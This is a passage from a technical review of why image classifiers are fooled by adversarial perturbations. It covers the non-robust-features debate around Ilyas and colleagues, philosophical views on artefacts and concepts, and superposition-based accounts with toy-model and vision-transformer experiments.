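| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last training set, pictures that look like dogs to a person are labelled "frog". A classifier that learned this labelling would get almost every ordinary CIFAR-10 test image wrong, and one that learned nothing would get about 10% right. The classifier trained on this set got 43.7% right. The set contained no pictures of frogs labelled "frog", so the classifier must have learned to recognise frogs from something the perturbations added to pictures of dogs. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes.

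Ilyas and colleagues also tested how often the new classifier relied on the visible content instead. When they shifted the labels of the CIFAR-10 test images in the same way, so that "frog" was the right answer for a dog, its accuracy was only 16.2%. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed for a robust model, which small perturbations seldom fool. This time the new classifier's accuracy was 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. These perturbations contained no pattern it could learn from, so it learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

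The same account may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one network's features should often reverse another's. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the images with shifted labels, which they had perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained in the ordinary way instead.

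### Removing the non-robust features

If sensitivity comes from patterns in the data, removing them should make standard training produce a less sensitive network. Nobody can list these patterns and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter. For each training image x, they took another image at random and altered it until the robust model represented it almost as it represented x, by minimising

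‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂.

Here g is the model's last hidden layer and x′ is the altered image, which receives the label of x. Features that the robust model uses should still predict this label, but other features should not, because they mostly come from the randomly chosen starting image. For comparison, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way, using a standard model instead of the robust one. They then trained models on each dataset with standard training and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

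| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images filtered by the robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images filtered by the standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% at the smaller budget. The result also held when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the images do not simply encode the filter's weights. Standard training therefore does not make every network extremely sensitive regardless of the data. But the filtered data gave much less protection than adversarial training, which was also used to produce the filter.

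The protection is also narrower than the table suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built similar datasets and applied AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks that RobustBench uses. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, they report a robust accuracy of 12.37% in one test of ordinary supervised training. Across four ways of training on such data, the lowest robust accuracy was 0.23%. They conclude that the sensitivity comes partly from the data and partly from the models.

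### What an explanation in human terms would leave out

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an explanation such as "the network answered 'bird' because it found a wing and a beak" can be true but incomplete, because the faint patterns also contribute to the score and on some pictures determine it. They conclude that, as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They apply this to feature visualisation, arguing that the constraints that make its pictures easier to read may do so by hiding patterns that the network uses.

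According to the argument from small perturbations, a layer holds no human concepts because its response changes while the wings and beaks stay the same. This does not follow, because a layer that represents both wings and a faint bird-like pattern would also change its response. But a researcher who had named every wing and beak detector in that layer still could not predict its response to a perturbed picture.

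A classifier can reach 43.7% accuracy when only non-robust features help it, but that figure does not measure how much such an explanation leaves out, because an ordinary network may depend on these features to a different extent. Adversarial training, which is supposed to make a network drop them, lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by less than five percentage points, so a network can give most of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 without them.

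### Replies from other researchers

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test the claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces the six comments that resulted. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who were sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the experiment with wrong-looking labels and found the same effect. None of the participants reported a failed replication.

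Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, examined whether perturbations in the random-label experiment might strengthen robust features just enough for a classifier to learn from them. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Because the labels are random, half the images newly labeled "cat" go from 1 to 1.1 and half from −1 to −0.9, so the average becomes 0.1. A classifier can learn this weak correlation and use it to recognize ordinary cats. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of these images, and it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test images, well above chance. With shifted labels, the same method scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The random-label result therefore overstates the power of non-robust features, and the lower figure of 43.7% from the shifted-label experiment is better evidence.

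Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for examples of these patterns in pictures of trucks and frogs. No simple direction in the pictures was clearly both useful and non-robust, but combining many weak ones produced a feature that was both. As a hypothetical example, if 400 unrelated patterns each have an average of only a tenth of their standard deviation, each indicates the right class 54% of the time. In their sum, the average grows to 40 standard deviations of a single pattern, while the random variation grows only to 20. The sum is right about 98% of the time, yet shifting each pattern toward the wrong class by a fifth of its standard deviation is enough to reverse it.

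Goh's other construction shows a weakness in the formal definition of useful, non-robust features. A mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one meets the definition, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Such mixtures cannot explain the result of the experiment with shifted labels, because a perturbation would reverse only the fragile part, and the classifier would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label.

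#### Perturbations with nothing to teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no useful pattern at all. The method looks for a perturbation that makes one network f give the target label t while ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ keep giving the true label y. It minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y).

Nakkiran perturbed CIFAR-10 images with budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2, then repeated the training experiment with shifted labels. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the newly trained classifier.

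| Perturbation | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations exploit a peculiarity of one network. They fooled that network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another, and a classifier trained on them learned only the visible content. A classifier trained on ordinary L∞ perturbations followed the visible content more often than the faint pattern, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found with their L2 perturbations. Whether a network relies more on the visible content or the faint pattern evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

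An artificial task shows how such peculiarities can arise. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves the task and withstands very large perturbations. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its classification of almost every test image. Stopping training early produced a robust classifier, so the sensitivity came from memorising the wrong labels.

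In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so fixing faults in the models would not be enough to eliminate them all. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between models and that models learn nothing useful from them, as the researchers' own account of transfer predicts.

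*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) questions whether the result depends on perturbations. Wallace trained a model on images that were all mislabelled but otherwise unaltered, and it still classified ordinary test images with some success. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the mistakes of a moderately good network contain information. If the network tends to label anything on a green background as a frog, a new network trained on its mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs, which often gives the right answer. They think the same process explains their own experiment. The example also shows that a network can learn from wrong-looking labels without using a pattern invisible to people, since anyone can see a green background.

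#### Usefulness for other tasks

Li and colleagues accept that the patterns help with classification but doubt that this makes them real features, since a meaningless mark added to every picture of a dog would help too. They propose a harder test of whether a network can learn something useful from the patterns without being told the labels. They used three methods that train without labels. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to represent two altered copies of one picture alike, *masked image modelling* trains it to fill in missing patches, and a *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear probe on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

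On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across all methods, including supervised training, was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.14 with a diffusion model, while robust features had ratios of 0.88 and 0.86, respectively. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. In line with this, adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

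The low ratios may have another cause. The images in the non-robust dataset look mostly like the random pictures they started from. A method that does not use labels gains little from encoding a faint pattern when it can learn from the visible objects, and those objects do not match the labels that the probe must predict. The test may therefore show only that these methods fail to learn the patterns, not that the patterns have nothing to do with frogs or dogs. The poor transfer between ways of learning is harder to explain this way, because that result does not depend on the filtered images.

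*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) challenges a different part of the account, the idea that the patterns mean nothing to people. A perturbation made for one network looks like noise, so Menn, Feng and Lee averaged perturbations from 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture for each network. After they reversed the sign of the average and increased its contrast, it resembled the object in the picture. Twelve people who saw only these averaged perturbations chose the correct label from 20 options about 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

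With every colour value changed by 0.02, the averaged perturbations reduced the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%. This suggests that perturbations work partly by weakening the visible shape of the object, which people also use. However, averaging keeps what hundreds of networks have in common and removes whatever is specific to a few, so the experiment does not show whether the removed part is noise or patterns that people do not use.

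*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that researchers still do not agree on the mechanism behind adversarial examples, and attributes them to the way networks pack many features into few dimensions.

### Artefacts or discoveries?

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts from Ilyas and colleagues that the patterns predict the labels of new pictures, so they are not random noise. But Buckner argues that being predictive does not make a pattern real, because an *artefact*, something introduced by the method of observation, can also be predictive. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light comes from, although its shape depends largely on the lens. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest regularly gave Buckner a visual migraine. The jagged shapes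 it produced were not part of the forest, but they were a perfect sign of being there.

Buckner also does not accept the opposite inference, that a pattern must be an artefact if people cannot see it. Some birds, for example, have an additional type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real and may matter when the birds choose a mate.

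Both points involve an old problem about which patterns to trust. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, yet only "green" seems sensible for predicting the colour of later ones. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that follows useful properties. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust our own categories, but no reason to think that all others will fail. A network that groups things differently might find equally dependable patterns, for instance ones that predict how proteins fold.

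Whether something is an artefact can also depend on the purpose. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is and a bad guide to how high it is. Buckner suggests three ways of deciding about a network's patterns:

- Sort them into types and find out what causes each. Researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in some generated images to one step in the generating networks, and were then able to reduce them.
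- Look for the same pattern with very different methods. If it keeps appearing, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them.
- Try to use the pattern to change something. If altering a pattern in a protein chain lets scientists produce a particular fold, the pattern is probably more than an artefact.

Existing experiments give mixed results on the second test. Non-robust features pass when researchers vary the network's design, as Ilyas and colleagues did with five designs, but do badly when researchers vary how the network learns, as Li and colleagues did. Buckner foresaw that researchers who don't know what produces a feature cannot tell which aspects of the method to vary.

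#### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2023), as summarised by Freiesleben, argues that networks develop *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts. These representations play the role of a concept in some inferences but capture neither its meaning nor its relations to other concepts. For example, a network that sorts photographs for a clothes shop could use a wool-like texture as a proxy for "sweater". The texture would let the network infer the label, but not that the object keeps people warm or has sleeves. Partly because of Ilyas and colleagues' results, Boge also thinks that networks can develop proxies for scientific concepts that people have not yet formed.

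Whether an image classifier has a concept depends on what having a concept requires. If it requires understanding how "sweater" relates to "sleeve" and "warm", a classifier doesn't have the concept even if no perturbation ever fools it. Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation and functional role, are weaker. Under them, a proxy can represent a concept to some degree, and perturbations help show where the proxy stops matching the concept.

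#### The panda's shape and the gibbon's texture

Freiesleben's own view starts from a well-known adversarial example by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network classified a perturbed picture of a panda as a "gibbon". Freiesleben argues that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all human concepts and no others. But the network may still have the concept of a panda's shape. Pandas and gibbons have such different shapes that the animal's shape should outweigh the texture, even if the network detects a very gibbon-like texture. On this reading, the network goes wrong in how much weight it gives to each feature.

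This diagnosis is plausible, although nobody has shown that a gibbon-like texture changed the label in this example. It also fits the calculation with two measurements, where the classifier gave the fragile measurement nine times as much influence on a typical score as the sturdy one because the fragile one was more reliable on ordinary data. The sturdy measurement could outweigh the fragile one only if training rewarded something besides accuracy on ordinary data. People have a reason to rank shape above texture, since an animal with a panda's shape and a gibbon's texture is still a panda.

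Freiesleben makes a similar point about causes. People who own more pets may repay their loans more often, but buying a bird does not make anyone more creditworthy. A model that approves a loan after such a purchase treats a correlation as a cause. Freiesleben also speculates that people do not use most of the concepts that are useful for prediction.

### Three kinds of unused pattern

The phrase "non-human concept" covers patterns that raise different problems for interpretability. Some are patterns that people do not use but could learn. Freiesleben suggests that people ignore the typical texture of sweaters because other features are more predictive and easier to see from a distance. A textile expert could still learn the texture, and by Freiesleben's definition it is a human concept once people can recognise and discuss it. Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations suggest that some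 of what looks like noise is also learnable. An explanation in human terms can include such patterns once someone names them.

Other patterns may be impossible for people to learn to recognize. The sum of 400 weak cues may be one, and a real network could combine many thousands. A person could write down the formula and check it with a computer, but might never be able to tell from a picture whether the pattern is present. Buckner observes that an explanation of this kind may never produce the feeling of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to explanation. Proving that people cannot learn a given pattern is difficult, since they may have failed so far only because nobody has found a good way to display it.

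A pattern can also hold only within one dataset. If most of the sweaters in a dataset were photographed against a grey wall, a grey background will predict "sweater" in that dataset but not elsewhere. Testing on images from the same dataset cannot rule this out, so Ilyas and colleagues also used CIFAR-10.1, a later set of test images for the same ten classes. The classifier trained with shifted labels scored 44% on it, and the one trained with random labels scored 55%. The patterns are therefore not limited to the original dataset, although the two sets could share selection biases that images from elsewhere would not have.

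Whether people can grasp a pattern is a separate question from whether it holds outside the dataset. The grey wall is easy to see but useless elsewhere, while a sum of faint cues could hold for sweaters everywhere and still be invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary perturbations can reverse patterns that predict the label, but they do not establish which of those patterns people could learn or which belong only to the dataset. People would need a larger vocabulary to describe the patterns they could learn, whereas better data is the remedy for patterns that belong only to the dataset. A dependable pattern that nobody can grasp would permanently limit explanations in human terms.

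## Does packing many features into few dimensions make a network sensitive?

A perturbation can also change a network's answer through features unrelated to that answer. This can happen when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activity in one feature produces false readings of others (*interference*). If interference causes much of the sensitivity, a layer could represent ordinary human concepts and still be sensitive to tiny perturbations.

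### How features can outnumber dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research, give an example with two features and only one number to store them in. Suppose the features are "wheel" and "beak", each with the value 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if not, and the layer stores

h = wheel − beak.

A later stage sets its "wheel" value to h when h is positive and to 0 otherwise. It sets its "beak" value to −h when h is negative and to 0 otherwise. Both values are correct for a picture with only a wheel (h = 1), only a beak (h = −1) or neither (h = 0). They are wrong only when the picture contains both, because h is then 0, which makes both values 0.

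If wheels and beaks each appear independently in 1% of pictures, both appear in 0.01%. A layer with one dimension that used it only for wheels would miss the beak in 1% of pictures. Sharing the dimension therefore works well when features are *sparse*, meaning absent from most inputs.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training finds such arrangements. Their toy model takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to reconstruct the original as

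x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of learned constants. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In one experiment, the model had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was present in every input, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs, and the features in each pair had opposite directions, like "wheel" and "beak" above. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

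Larger layers have much more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable, however. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for n features in m dimensions: at least one pair must have an overlap, positive or negative, of size

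√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is about 0.2.

Superposition would explain units like the one Olah and colleagues found, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, but such units don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can make every unit respond to several features while the features' directions stay at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

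### How small false readings add up

Suppose a layer's representation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

To read a target feature t, a later unit takes the dot product of h with the direction vₜ. Since vₜ has length 1, the result is

vₜ · h = aₜ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vₜ), summed over every other feature i.

The first term is the target's own activation, and the sum is interference. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference is usually small. A later unit can remove most of it by subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to 0. An attacker can get past the threshold by slightly raising every feature with a positive overlap and slightly lowering every feature with a negative one.

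As an example, suppose that 100 other features each overlap the target by 0.1. This takes very little packing. If the 100 features are at right angles to one another and the target's direction is 0.1 times their sum, 101 features fit in 100 dimensions. Suppose also that the attacker can change the features' values directly. Changing the target by δₜ and the others by δ₁ to δ₁₀₀ shifts the target's reading by

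δₜ + 0.1 × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀₀).

With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can raise all 101 features by ε, which shifts the reading by ε + 100 × 0.1ε = 11ε. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest shift by changing each feature in proportion to its weight in this sum. The shift is then ε times the length of the weight vector, or ε√(1² + 100 × 0.1²) = √2 ε ≈ 1.41ε. Without overlap, the shift would be at most ε under either norm.

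In an ordinary picture, three of the 100 features might have an activation of 1 and produce interference of 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 would remove this interference. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, an attacker could shift the target's reading by 0.55, which is enough to pass the threshold even if the target and all the other features are absent. Without the overlap, the attacker could shift the reading by only 0.05.

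The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, where many tiny contributions with the same sign add up to a large one. Superposition adds a reason why a network would give weight to inputs that are irrelevant to the feature it is reading. This differs from the account based on non-robust features, which a network responds to because they help predict the label, since interference is a side effect of packing many features into few dimensions and doesn't help prediction.

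In the lopsided example, only the target is easy to shift, but superposition also makes features easier to shift on average. Shi and colleagues' bound on total overlap implies that, for n features with directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the root-mean-square of the largest L2 shifts is at least √(n/m) × ε. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is √5 × ε, or about 2.2 times the budget. The number of features per dimension should therefore be a rough guide to sensitivity.

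### Experiments where the features are known

Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy models, where the inputs are the features themselves. They allowed L2 perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. Using the gradient to search for perturbations worked badly for very sparse features, because the output units and their gradients were 0 about 99% of the time. So they calculated the most damaging perturbation for each feature from its overlaps with other features, then used the one that did the most damage overall.

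Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data may not help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were still hesitant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that do not involve it.

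In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments to 100 features in 20 dimensions and tested the link in both directions. They first varied the amount of superposition by training 30 models at different levels of sparsity, with features present in anywhere from 10% to 100% of inputs. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

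Changing the sparsity also changes the models' test inputs, so this experiment does not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that this difference should, if anything, make the sparser models look more robust. Their other experiment avoids the problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and changing the training. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. When they compared one standard model with one robust model, the average interference was about twice as large in the standard one.

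Two results suggest that vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the models stored features in opposite pairs, and robust models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others. Opposite pairs may be relatively safe because each feature overlaps only one other, and the overlap is negative. When one feature is active, it pushes the other's reading below 0, which ReLU then sets to 0.

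#### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy model to study why adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi suggests that adversarial training makes a model stop representing non-robust features, which a perturbation can easily overwrite, so the remaining features need less packing.

To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and called them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. The model with standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels, so it had room for the non-robust ones.

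The design makes this outcome likely. The attacker's L2 budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average length of an input, while no non-robust feature could exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore change any non-robust feature by several times its maximum value. Leaving out a weak feature also adds little to the model's error, because the error depends on squared differences and the squares of 0.2 and 6.0 differ by a factor of 900. "Non-robust" here just means weak, because the model reconstructs its inputs and has no labels to predict. The experiment shows how the two accounts could work together, but real non-robust features might behave differently.

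### Predicting the best perturbation

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a small task that requires a model to classify its inputs rather than reconstruct them. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. After any perturbation, the researchers can add up the evidence again to check whether the correct class has changed, whereas with photographs this requires human judgement.

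The network compresses its input x into h = Ex and gives each class c the score w_c · h, where w_c is the direction of that class. Because h has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the class directions must overlap. The networks were more than 95% accurate on unperturbed inputs.

The best perturbation follows from a short proof. An attacker who wants to change the answer from class a to class b has to raise the difference between their scores, which is (w_b − w_a) · Ex. A perturbation δ changes this difference by

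(w_b − w_a) · Eδ = g · δ, where g = Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

The dot product g · δ can never exceed the length of g times the length of δ, and it reaches this limit when δ points in the same direction as g. With an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖.

In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters h along nearly the same direction that the network uses to score that class. The attacker's best change to an input that carries evidence for a third class c is therefore approximately proportional to w_c · w_b − w_c · w_a. This difference is 0 if all the directions are at right angles, so the attacker gains nothing by changing evidence for other classes. When the directions overlap, evidence for an unrelated class can change the answer.

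A network could represent three classes in two dimensions with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). An input contains 0.4 units of evidence for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3. The network represents it as (0.4, 0.6) and correctly classifies it as class 2. Adding 0.2 units of evidence for class 3 moves the representation to about (0.54, 0.46). The network now classifies the input as class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence and the evidence for class 1 has not changed.

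If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, evidence for class 3 would raise the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally and could not reverse their order. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions, so the difference comes only from how the directions are arranged. This supports Gorton and Lewis's conjecture that the number of features per dimension does not fully determine vulnerability.

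#### How well the prediction works

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with perturbations found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about 0.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network g is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the search follows gradients. Adding a ReLU to the output barely changed the results. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, still had a similarity of 0.55 with the formula in the largest networks.

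Experiments that varied the amount of superposition give stronger evidence. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any perturbation that changed the answer also changed which class had the most evidence. The table shows how accuracy under attack changed as the number of classes per dimension increased.

| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
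|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Another test kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes left the evidence for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts.

#### Transfer between networks

The formula also suggests why some perturbations transfer between networks. If rotating the directions in one network produces the directions in another, every overlap is the same in both, so the same perturbation works best on both. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs were often active together during training. Networks usually arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less, which leaves fewer possible arrangements.

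When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Real networks trained on the same photographs might share arrangements for the same reason, although they might also share non-robust features.

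### Evidence from image classifiers

In a real classifier, nobody has a complete list of the features, and the attacker changes pixels instead of features. Stevinson and colleagues avoided the first problem by studying the last layer, where the weights give the class directions. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and reduced the representation to between 2 and 10 dimensions just before the class scores.

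For each successful attack, they calculated two lists of values covering every class except the original and wrong ones, whose scores an attack changes by design. The first list gives the overlap between each class's direction and the direction from the original class to the wrong one. The second gives how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's score, according to the gradient. For example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", consistent with the overlaps. The table gives the average correlation between the two lists and the network's accuracy for an L∞ budget of 2/255.

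| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation was much stronger when the classes had to share dimensions. A ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional bottleneck was 94.5% accurate and had a correlation of 0.80, so the poor accuracy of the narrowest transformer does not explain this. The pattern also appeared without an explicit bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

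The last two columns are a problem for superposition as a general explanation. With two dimensions, the attacks overturned about 80% of the correct answers. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions no longer need to overlap much, yet the attacks still overturned about 85%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity, because robust accuracy was uniformly low while accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures fell as the bottleneck narrowed. But removing most of the interference between classes in the last layer did not make the network robust. Interference in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure, could still be responsible.

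The correlations also don't show that overlap between class directions causes attacks to succeed. When directions overlap, pushing a representation from "truck" towards "car" also changes the scores of other classes, regardless of why a tiny change in the pixels moved the representation so far. The correlations may therefore reflect only the overlaps' ability to predict an attack's side effects.

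#### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

To study earlier layers, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features and less interference should be easier to describe.

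Other changes could have the same effect. For example, a robust network might discard fine detail, so that its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of an alternative explanation, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested for possible confounding factors. Researchers also know of no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot yet repeat the experiment that worked in the toy models.

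Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active for 100,000 images before and after two kinds of attack. If attacks work by slightly activating many overlapping features, the count should rise.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Original images | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
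| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The average in the last stage rose from 126 to 351 with projected gradient descent but hardly changed with the fast gradient sign method. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps is better at exploiting the interference that accumulates through the layers.

The jump to 351 fits the prediction, but other accounts could explain it. Dong and colleagues found that attacked images often produce unusual activations, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need many more features to describe the unusual ones.

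#### A measure that gives a different answer

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a different measure, also based on sparse autoencoders. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and then the *effective number of features*,

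F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as only about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, F, by the number of units gives the measure of superposition, so a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than units. In 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 units, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the superposition calculated directly from the models' weights.

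Adversarial training sometimes reduced the effective number of features and sometimes increased it. In small networks that distinguished two classes, it raised the number to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. Networks with few units tended to lose features, while wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold.

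Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the size of the network. A network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, but one without enough capacity has to give some up, as the original hypothesis predicts. They can't explain some patterns, such as cases where mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it.

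The results for the deepest layers of ResNet-18 seem to contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who used autoencoders and found robust networks easier to describe in every stage they report. The two studies used different images and different measures, and neither measured the overlaps directly. Bereska and colleagues' count reflects how evenly activation is spread over the autoencoder's features, so it can rise even if no features overlap more strongly. It also depends on the autoencoder's size and training, so they recommend using it to compare networks rather than to find the true number of features. Shi and colleagues, who review both studies, conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks and whether vulnerability requires it.

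### Sufficient but not necessary

The results from the small classifiers are good evidence that superposition can be enough to make a network sensitive. Forcing classes to share dimensions created adversarial examples, and giving each class its own dimension removed them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can be sufficient. They expect other weaknesses to matter more in some networks, since an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

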